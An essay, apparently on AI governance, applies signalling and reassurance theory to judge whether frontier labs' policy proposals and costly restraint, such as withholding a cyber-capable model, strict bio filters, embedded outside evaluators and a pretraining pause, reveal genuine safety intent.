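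The difference between the October draft and the November essay has at least two possible explanations. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may have always wanted stronger rules than his lobbyists thought they could get. The company's revised legislative text should show which is closer to the truth. If it includes licensed evaluators and lets the government act before going to court, the essay was a good guide to what Anthropic lobbies for.

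### Can a rule help its proposer and the public?

A rule can be good even if the company backing it stands to gain. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It stood to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would stop competitors from undercutting those with CFCs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. If evaluators embedded at OpenAI or Google catch a dangerous model, the public is just as safe whether Anthropic proposed embedding them out of conviction or to slow those companies down.

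Motive matters because legislators rely on labs for technical advice about details that few outsiders understand, and a self-interested lab can shape those details in its own favour. The scrubber rule is an example of how this can happen when people agree on a goal and leave its form to an industry.

When a lab supports a rule stricter than its current practice, that is among the more useful signs that it is willing to be bound, since a lab gives up little by asking for what it already does. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence than its proposal of a 60- to 90-day wait. Such support isn't conclusive, because the rule may still hurt the lab's rivals more. A lab with a large lead might accept a cap on everyone's progress for that reason.

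It also helps to see how a lab reacts when a rule changes to remove the lab's advantage while protecting the public equally well. A lab that supports costly audits should not object to exempting companies too small to build dangerous models. Clark's concern for smaller companies under the RAISE Act is the opposite of what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, although a large company that dislikes a bill may also mention small companies because doing so helps its case.

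A company's proposals can be compared with the views of people who have no commercial stake. Safety advocates and Anthropic both wanted outside evaluators, but the advocates wanted the government to license them, while Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. When a company and its usual allies agree on the goal but disagree about the form, the company's interests may have shaped its position on that point. The comparison can also work in a company's favour, as when Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed with Amodei's November position on state law and liability.

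Private drafts deserve more weight than public essays because a confidential bill goes to people who might enact it, while a chief executive's essay is also written for employees, customers and investors. The October leak is valuable evidence partly because Anthropic didn't expect the public to read it. No comparable draft from OpenAI, Google or Meta has leaked, so we can't check their public statements in the same way, and it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is the only lab whose private requests are weaker than its public ones.

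Labs' requests for relief from rules need the same scrutiny as their requests for new ones. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta reasonably argued that fifty different sets of state rules would be wasteful, and that one good federal law could replace them. But OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. A lab that wants uniform rules for the public's sake should be willing to accept a federal law at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

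Finally, a lab risks little by asking for a strict law that has no chance of passing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. If a bill with real blocking powers comes close to becoming law, the amendments each lab asks for will be much better evidence than anything it has published so far.

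## When does costly restraint tell outsiders anything?

A lab that cared only about winning might delay a model or turn down revenue if it expected a large enough reward for looking responsible. Such sacrifices still look like better evidence of good intentions than endorsing a doomed bill. Signalling theory, which began with a study of hiring, explains when a sacrifice reveals something about whoever makes it.

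In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Before being hired, applicants can get an education, which doesn't make anyone better at the job. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least y* of education and 1 to everybody else.

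A less productive applicant will skip the education if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. A more productive applicant will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. Everybody meets a requirement below 1, and nobody meets one above 2. The sorting depends on education costing the more productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, however high that cost was.

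Sorting can also be wasteful. If half the applicants are more productive, half are less productive, and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so everyone is worse off. A lab's restraint may at least make something safer.

### Why the size of the sacrifice is not enough

Suppose that holding back a model costs any lab 110. A safety-minded lab values the added safety at 40, so its net cost is 70, while a purely commercial lab places no value on the safety and bears the full 110. Outsiders reward a lab they believe is safety-minded, for example with contracts, talented recruits or lighter regulation.

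| Value of being believed | Safety-minded lab's gain from restraint | Commercial lab's gain from restraint | Who restrains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −10 | −50 | Neither |
| 100 | 30 | −10 | Only the safety-minded lab |
| 120 | 50 | 10 | Both |

A signal separates two types only if the sincere type gains by sending it and the insincere type does not. Here that requires

70 < value of being believed < 110.

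A lab that restrains itself gives up 110 in every row, but outsiders can identify the safety-minded lab by its restraint when being believed is worth 100 and not when it is worth 120. To interpret a sacrifice, outsiders therefore need to know what the lab expected to gain from it. The first row also shows that a sincere lab may not restrain itself if nobody rewards it for doing so.

The last row assumes that outsiders keep giving the full reward to every lab that restrains itself. In Spence's model, employers compare applicants' education with their later performance and adjust their pay offers. Outsiders who noticed the commercial lab's imitation would likewise reduce the reward. Suppose that half of all labs are safety-minded and that the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence that a restrained lab is one of them. If complete confidence is worth 120, imitation is worthwhile only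 while outsiders are at least 92 per cent (110/120) sure. The commercial lab would then end up imitating about one time in eleven. At a reward of 165, it would imitate half the time and outsiders would be two-thirds sure. The reward would have to reach 220 for the lab to always imitate, and outsiders would then learn nothing from seeing restraint.

This correction depends on feedback that the public may never get. An employer soon finds out whether a new worker is any good, but a lab's restraint can look the same for years whatever its motive. But a frontier lab makes new claims about safety every few months, so it may want a reputation for honesty that leads people to believe the next one. Spence's applicants look for work too rarely to have a reason to build such a reputation.

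### When words are enough

Cheap talk can be informative even though the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning a statement. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject describe the two extremes. Words can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same response to the facts, but nothing useful when their interests are completely opposed.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyze what a speaker can credibly tell a listener when their interests only partly align. The speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants to set restrictions equal to the danger, and the lab wants them 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a lab whose model was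 at 60 would report 50, so exact figures can't be credible.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the lab says only whether the danger is below or above 70, and the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. A lab with a danger level of 60 would want restrictions of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully reports "below". A lab at 80 would want 70, so it truthfully reports "above". A lab at exactly 70 would want 60, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to lie. In this example, no report with more than two ranges would be credible. If the lab wanted restrictions 25 points below the danger level instead of 10, even the two-range report would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

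By this reasoning, a lab's broad warning that its model is dangerous can be more believable than its precise assurance that the model is safe enough, especially when the warning invites restrictions the lab doesn't want. But some warnings also advertise how powerful a product is, which makes them easier to fake.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A lab's own unaudited safety claim is close to cheap talk, while a report by embedded evaluators who may publish freely is much closer to verifiable disclosure. If a lab can't lie, its silence becomes suspicious, because a lab with good results would want to publish them.

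Silence is less suspicious in AI than in many industries because labs have legitimate reasons for it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, notes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that disclosing the information needed to show that a developer poses no significant danger may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He suggests that neutral auditors confirm certain claims without sharing all the evidence. He also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, which would make lying riskier without making honest labs reveal their secrets.

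### How far should a signal change one's mind?

Real signals rarely separate labs perfectly. Suppose that an outsider thinks a lab is as likely to be sincere as not, and that sincere labs take a certain step 80 per cent of the time while other labs take it 40 per cent of the time. If the lab takes the step, Bayes' rule gives

P(sincere | step) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

If the lab takes the step, the outsider's confidence that it is sincere should rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Not taking the step is stronger evidence and should lower that confidence from 50 to 25 per cent, because only 20 per cent of sincere labs fail to take it, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

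The cost of the step matters only if it makes insincere labs less likely than sincere ones to take it, since cost itself isn't in the formula. If 50 per cent of each group would take a costly step, seeing a lab take it doesn't change the outsider's confidence that the lab is sincere. If 80 per cent of sincere labs and 10 per cent of insincere ones would take a low-cost step, seeing a lab take it raises her confidence from 50 to 89 per cent.

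People who agree on the strength of the evidence can still reach different conclusions about the lab. A sceptic who starts at 20 per cent should move to 33 per cent after the original step, and an admirer who starts at 80 per cent should move to 89. If the lab then takes a second, independent step that provides equally strong evidence, the person who started at 50 per cent reaches 80. But steps by the same lab are often not independent. A lab may publish a report and hire an auditor because its announced safety policy requires both, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

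Nobody has measured these percentages for frontier labs, and there are too few labs to do it well. Outsiders have to estimate how often an insincere lab would show restraint by considering what it would gain. This is much like guessing what a lab would have done without a commitment.

### Paying now or paying later

Political scientists have adapted signalling theory to governments that want others to believe a threat. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two methods. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. That punishment is an audience cost, the loss a promise-maker suffers when people who relied on its word see it broken.

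A lab sinks a cost when it delays a finished model, because it can't get the lost months back. It ties its hands when it signs contracts that require it to compensate customers if it weakens a safeguard. The lab loses that time even if it is sincere, but it pays compensation only if it breaks its promise. Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluffed with either method, and that they did better on average by tying their hands, although this also created a greater risk of war.

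If a sincere party loses nothing by tying its hands, a half-hearted promise looks suspicious. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains Fearon's reasoning: a government that meant to fight would make the strongest commitment available, so a limited one suggests weakness. But a sincere lab could lose by making a firm promise to stop, because stopping alone might make nobody safer. It may therefore want an escape clause, so including one is only weak evidence of insincerity. A lab has less excuse for vagueness about something it fully controls, such as whether its staff are free to raise safety concerns.

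One act can also both impose a cost now and change later incentives. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and strengthens the incentive to fight by making victory more likely. Bluffing becomes possible once his model includes both effects. Similarly, a lab that builds better security spends money now and makes a later promise about security cheaper to keep.

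A promise can work without revealing anything about whoever makes it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon distinguished the two. If a court would fine a lab more than it could gain by breaking a promise, outsiders can rely on that promise even if they distrust the lab. They need to judge the lab's character only where enforcement is lacking, as it is nearly everywhere at present.

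### Quek's four mechanisms

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. A sender can incur the cost now or later, and the final cost may or may not depend on whether it keeps its word. That gives four combinations, shown here with examples from AI.

| | Cost is the same whatever the lab does later | Cost depends on whether the lab keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
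| Lab pays now | Sunk cost: it delays a finished model | Reducible cost: it builds the security it has promised for its next model, and recovers some of the value by using it |
| Lab pays later | Instalment cost: it hosts evaluators year after year | Tying hands: it pays a penalty only if it breaks its promise |

Quek's example of an instalment cost is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must also guard and maintain it for years. If the sender can cancel the later payments, the signal is weaker and may need hand-tying to support it. Hosting embedded evaluators is a similar recurring burden. A lab that can remove them next year has shown only that it accepts the burden for now.

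A reducible cost is one that the sender has already incurred but can recover by following through. Quek compares it to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. The effort is wasted only if the person stays, since anyone who leaves has to pack anyway. Similarly, a lab that builds expensive safeguards before it needs them has wasted its money if it plans to drop them, but has merely spent it early if it intends to release only well-protected models.

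To see whether people respond to these differences, Quek ran four experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly set the threat's cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

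| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable, but low costs of either kind did no better than none. High instalment costs had no statistically clear effect compared with zero, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both low and high levels. If the pattern carries over to AI, a lab would gain little credibility from a small donation to safety research, but it might gain some from a modest investment that pays off only if it keeps its word.

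The first column of the table shows that the average rating at zero cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, even though a cost of zero means the same thing in each. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four. The wording seems to have mattered a great deal, so it is safer to compare costs within an experiment than to rank the mechanisms against one another. The experiments also tested threats instead of promises of restraint, and measured what people believed but not whether they were right. In an earlier study, Quek found that participants assigned strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without the signal.

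*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate models. It lists licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of instalment costs include tools that track chip use in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems, and its examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models. The report's three case studies cover military AI, governments' support for democratic values in AI, and companies' releases of language models.

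The scheme is useful for asking when a lab pays and whether it can get the money back, but it doesn't show that an insincere lab would refuse to pay. Interpretable models may sell better, and a testing facility may help a lab improve its products. A licensing requirement reveals even less about the companies subject to it, since they must comply whether or not they care about safety. A lab's support for the requirement before it became law can reveal something about that lab. CSET itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials without the right context may misread a signal.

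### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

The governments Fearon describes want to look willing to fight. A lab that promises restraint has the opposite task, which political scientists call reassurance. It wants to convince others that it won't exploit their trust.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that costly restraint can signal trustworthiness to outsiders if trustworthy parties will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a numerical version of Kydd's model that fits two labs deciding whether to slow down or race.

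| Type of lab | Both slow down | It races while the other slows down | Both race | It slows down while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose two labs play two rounds with the same stakes, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. Both types lose equally if a rival takes advantage of them, but only a hostile lab prefers racing alone to slowing down together. Each lab thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and outsiders would expect only benign labs to slow down in the first round. A benign lab that slows down can expect ⅓ × (2 + 2) − ⅔ × 1 = ⅔ over the two rounds, compared with ⅓ if it races. A hostile lab can expect ⅔ if it races at once, but only ⅓ × (1 + 2) − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ if it pretends to be benign and cheats in the second round. Each lab's first-round choice therefore reveals its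 type.

Whether costly restraint tells outsiders anything depends on the size of the first-round stakes. If they are only a fifth of the second-round stakes, a hostile lab does better by behaving well now and cheating when more is at stake. If they are three times as large, even a benign lab won't take the risk. With these numbers, outsiders can tell the two types apart after the first round only if its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. When a lab delays a minor product but has never had to delay its best model, outsiders may learn very little about whether it would.

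Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. Cooperation was more informative when more was at stake, because benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players ended up cooperating most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. But when initial trust was low, these pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at the stakes where the theory predicted the most cooperation. Good signals helped, but they made up for distrust less than the theory predicted.

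Yoder's 2026 paper gives three further reasons why reassurance is harder than showing resolve. One is that the balance of power can change. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still stop it, whatever it plans to do later. Labs currently depend on investors, chip suppliers and the tolerance of governments, so even a ruthless lab might behave well. If AI made that lab much richer and more independent, its earlier conduct would be a poor guide to its later conduct.

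Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the same difficulty for the United States, which might want to assure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today could become trivial compared with the gains from breaking the promise. They add that the sender may change, because new people take charge or because power alters what the current leaders want. A lab can replace its chief executive in a day, so even a signal that perfectly revealed the old chief executive's intentions might not help outsiders predict what the new one will do.

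Another reason is that restraint can harm those who sincerely practise it. A state can show resolve by buying weapons, which are useful if it has to fight, but to show peaceful intent it may have to make itself vulnerable. A sincere state may therefore hesitate and send only weak signals, which are easy to imitate. Similarly, a lab can show that it is determined to compete by building data centres it will use anyway, but it loses ground to its rivals if it slows down. Audiences may also be less willing to punish a broken assurance than an abandoned threat. Yoder cites experiments on voters that found this, and a lab's investors might likewise welcome the end of a costly promise.

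Finally, outsiders may not know why a lab showed restraint. A lab that delays a model might fear an accident, a lawsuit or bad reviews, or lack the computing power to serve it. A state negotiating over a single dispute usually wants others to know what it values most. But a sender trying to look benign has reason to attribute its good behaviour to the concern its audience cares about, and its bad behaviour to something less important.

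A competitor-contingent commitment is both an assurance and a threat. "We will slow down if our rivals do" also implies that the lab will race if they don't. Yoder notes that threats need assurances, because "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Rivals therefore have to believe both the assurance and the threat, and the assurance is usually harder to prove.

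### Who is the audience?

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) argues that the same signal from an AI developer can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who have different information and want to know different things.

Customers mostly want to know whether a product is reliable and whether the company will look after their data. If a lab delays a product to fix a security flaw, customers get fairly good evidence about this but little about how the lab would treat a danger to strangers. Recruits care more about the lab's purpose, and once they join they can compare its public statements with what it does internally. If many stay, that is some evidence that the lab is sincere, though high pay and valuable shares could also explain it.

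Regulators need to judge whether a lab would behave well without a law. A lab can try to persuade them by restraining itself while a bill is under discussion, but an insincere lab would do the same. Restraint that continues after the bill fails is more informative.

Rivals learn about the lab's abilities as well as its intentions. OpenAI showed caution when it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, but it also told competitors that it had an unusually powerful model. A rival might respond by slowing down too or by working faster to catch up.

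Investors want to know how much profit the managers would give up, and their reactions can sometimes make plain statements believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who want to cooperate, and finds that market actors under intense competition can help them by making costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. A leader with good intentions can then reveal them by announcing a plan to cooperate. Something similar could happen if a lab told shareholders that it would delay its next model and they repriced its shares at once. The announcement would then cost the lab money before it delayed anything. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in a share prospectus, a legal risk that a blog post usually doesn't carry.

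A lab might like to tell regulators that it is ready to slow down and investors that it will stay ahead. Because both groups can read public statements, reassuring one publicly carries more risk of alienating the other than doing so privately. Outsiders assessing a lab's promise of restraint therefore have reason to check what it tells investors.

In the earlier example, being believed was worth 100. Suppose 40 came from recruits, 35 from customers and 25 from regulators. If corporate customers began to pay more for a reputation for safety, raising the customer contribution from 35 to 55, the total would reach 120 and a commercial lab would gain by imitating a safety-minded one. Labs would then show more restraint, but the public would learn less from it about which labs are safety-minded. That could still be a good result for anyone who cares mainly about safety, as long as the rewards continue.

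Audiences also differ in how much they know. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants. Some highly productive workers then skip the signal, and better-informed firms hire them anyway. A lab whose safety work is well known to specialists may likewise see little reason to sign another public pledge. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean the lab has something to hide, but the public, lacking expert knowledge, can't easily tell such a lab from one that does.

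### Asking for limits on others

An other-binding demand usually fails Spence's test. A lab that asks the government to restrict its rivals gives up little by asking and gains if the government agrees. A safety-minded lab may ask because it fears what its rivals will do, and a commercial lab may ask because it wants their customers. Neither has a reason to stay silent, so outsiders can't use the request to tell them apart.

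Yoder similarly argues that an arms control agreement reassures the other side only if it favours that side, because a hostile state would also sign an agreement that gave it an advantage. This suggests that a lab's most convincing proposal is a rule that burdens the lab more than its rivals. A checkpoint that the leading lab would reach first meets this condition if that lab proposes it, but export controls on Chinese rivals do not, even if there are good arguments for them.

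A lab can still lose something by making demands on others. A lab that calls for tighter chip controls may annoy a supplier whose chips it needs, and one that asks for new government powers may find officials using them against it. Suppose that campaigning for a rule on rivals loses a lab goodwill worth 30, and that the rule would bring it 50 in extra business. A safety-minded lab that values the added safety at 40 gains 60 by campaigning, and a commercial lab gains 20. Both campaign, so outsiders can't tell them apart, even though both lose goodwill. If legislators redesigned the rule so that it brought the lab no extra business, the safety-minded lab would still gain 10, while the commercial lab would lose 30. Continuing to campaign would then be a costly signal that a lab cares about the danger.

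Even that signal wouldn't show that the lab would restrain itself. Its leaders could sincerely believe that rivals are dangerous and be wrong to think their own lab is safe. The campaign would be better evidence of self-restraint if the lab accepted the same rule for itself, or let outsiders check that it was already following it.

Labs can also reveal their priorities with less sacrifice by ranking their requests. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits to caring more about one issue gives up its chance of a concession on the other, which makes the admission believable even though it is only talk. In most policy submissions, labs ask for many things without saying which they would trade away. If a lab told the White House that it would give up its requests on energy and copyright to get chip controls,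 officials could believe that it really wanted the controls. They would still have to work out whether it wanted them for safety or for market share.

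## What have labs given up, and what does it show?

When a lab ranks its requests, it is still only making statements. Labs have also acted in ways that can lose them money or time, by withholding finished models, turning customers away, giving outsiders access and postponing training. What such an act shows depends on how much the lab expected to lose when it decided, which may differ a good deal from its actual loss. It also depends on whether a lab that cared only about profit would have done the same.

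### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

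OpenAI gave up little by delaying the full release of GPT-2, because it had no product to sell. It lost some goodwill among researchers, who expected to be able to check each other's work, and many of them accused it of seeking publicity. It did get publicity, in the same year that it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. A purely commercial lab might also have chosen a staged release, so OpenAI's choice is very weak evidence of its motives. It isn't evidence of bad faith either, because OpenAI had written in its charter the year before that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

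Anthropic's first case is harder to judge. The company had a working version of Claude by summer 2022 but didn't release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. CSET's October 2023 report on costly signals treated the delay as an instalment cost. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report argued that by waiting, Anthropic had shown it preferred not to join the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

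Anthropic's delay of Claude's release is some evidence that it wanted to avoid starting a race, though much weaker evidence than the eventual size of the market suggests. In hindsight Anthropic gave up a fortune, since ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, but hardly anyone foresaw this in the summer of 2022. OpenAI itself introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic was also a small, young company that would have struggled to serve millions of people. OpenAI also waited, testing GPT-4 for more than six months after it finished training the model in August 2022. Anthropic's delay may not have prevented a race, since some people suspect that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its staff had heard about Claude.

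CSET's interpretation caused trouble at OpenAI because one of the report's three authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, describes an email in which Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He then allegedly tried to have her removed by misrepresenting some board members' views to others, which helped convince the board that it couldn't trust him. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat.

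The quarrel suggests that a lab's chief executive thought public credit for restraint was worth arguing over, and that a commercial lab might therefore be willing to give something up to earn it. It doesn't settle whether CSET was right about Claude.

### What did Anthropic lose by holding back Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to offer to the public. *The Deferral Trap* explains that the company thought the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

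Anthropic had models of this class from February but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model it then offered to everyone, Fable 5, had extra guardrails that passed suspicious requests to an older model.

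The lost revenue is hard to estimate. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, so sales more than doubled while most customers couldn't use Mythos, its best model. If a general release would have added 5 per cent to second-quarter revenue, Anthropic gave up nearly $600 million, and if it would have added 20 per cent, $2.3 billion. Both percentages are guesses, and if Anthropic was short of computing power, selling Mythos more widely would have displaced some sales of its other models.

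The lost lead may have mattered more. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, and it had kept Mythos from customers for half that time. However, a lab can still use a withheld model for its own research, where a lead may be most valuable.

A commercial lab might also have held Mythos back. If hackers had used the model to shut down hospitals, the lab would have faced lawsuits and probably harsh regulation. The model may also have been expensive to run. Masnick (2026), editor of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote that Anthropic's early talk about Mythos was either superb marketing hype or appropriate caution, and most likely something in between. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but "not magical".

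Suppose a sincere lab would hold back such a model 90 per cent of the time and a commercial one 50 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would become 64 per cent confident that the lab was sincere. The numbers are invented, but a moderate shift seems about right. Four months is a long time to keep a finished product off the market, and a company worried only about lawsuits might have settled for weaker safeguards sooner.

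Soon after the June release, someone found a jailbreak and Amazon told the government, which imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access because it had to, so the shutdown doesn't count as restraint.

### Turning customers away

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons put the company at a continuing disadvantage. According to Amodei, they are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes use their strictness as a selling point against Claude. He said the company had seen worrying results in trials of whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for weapons.

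Labs have other reasons for such filters. Anthropic's scaling policy requires them, so it was already committed to using them. A company would also fear that its product might help start an epidemic. But that fear would lead a commercial lab to look for the cheapest filter that kept it out of trouble, and to loosen one that drove away paying scientists. A lab that keeps blocking harmless questions for months is either more worried than its rivals or worse at building filters. Outsiders could find out which by sending the same set of harmless and dangerous questions to every lab's models. If Anthropic blocked more of both, it would be giving up business for extra protection, but if it blocked more harmless questions and no more dangerous ones, its filter would just be worse.

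In its dispute with the Pentagon, a much more powerful customer, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

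In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That is roughly what the company earned in a day by the third quarter of 2026, so losing the contract alone would have been a minor sacrifice. The designation put far more at risk, because other agencies and military contractors might also stop buying from Anthropic. When Anthropic first refused the Pentagon's terms, it may not have expected the government to go so far. Its later conduct is more informative, because by then it knew what it stood to lose and could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the terms.

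Giving in would have infuriated some of Anthropic's staff and customers, so the company gave up less by holding out than it seems. Even so, this is probably the strongest evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of money. But the principle was about how a government may use AI, and a company could feel strongly about surveillance while still racing to build more powerful models.

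### Evaluators inside the company

By mid-October, six METR researchers were working at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Anthropic had no veto over what they published, according to *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture have since placed evaluators there too.

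Hosting a few guests takes little money or staff time for a company of this size. The risk is what they might say. After looking at internal data and interviewing staff, METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Safety researchers found this alarming, but the report came out two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors may have read it as excellent news about the company's productivity. METR's criticism that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration was more awkward, because it cast doubt on the company's own account of its risks.

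Anthropic accepted some exposure that a secretive lab would have avoided, though its redactions limited what the public learned. Karpf objects that such monitors need government penalties behind them. That objection is about whether evaluators can control a lab, but inviting them still reveals something about the lab, since one with a great deal to hide would be less willing to do so. That inference was strongest in September, when Anthropic went first. OpenAI has since let in assessors too, and the White House Accord calls for outside checks at all six signatories, so having evaluators is now weak evidence about a lab. Labs differ more in how much they let evaluators see and publish.

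### The steps of 30 November

Anthropic announced several measures on 30 November 2026, and some news reports treated two of them as one. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a future model. It had also paused the general release of finished frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that neither step affects the models customers already have.

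The pretraining delay, from November to January, lasts at least six weeks and is meant to give the company time to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

The effect on the world is much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the lab starts the run later but with better methods. For the same reason, the commercial loss is probably also less than six weeks' worth of progress.

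Anthropic may have lost even less if it had other uses for the time. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is a fair point if the pause were a lie, but staff might see nothing to report if it were real and came at a convenient time.

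The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to do research on improving later models. This could have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with each such model, delaying its use to speed up work on the next.

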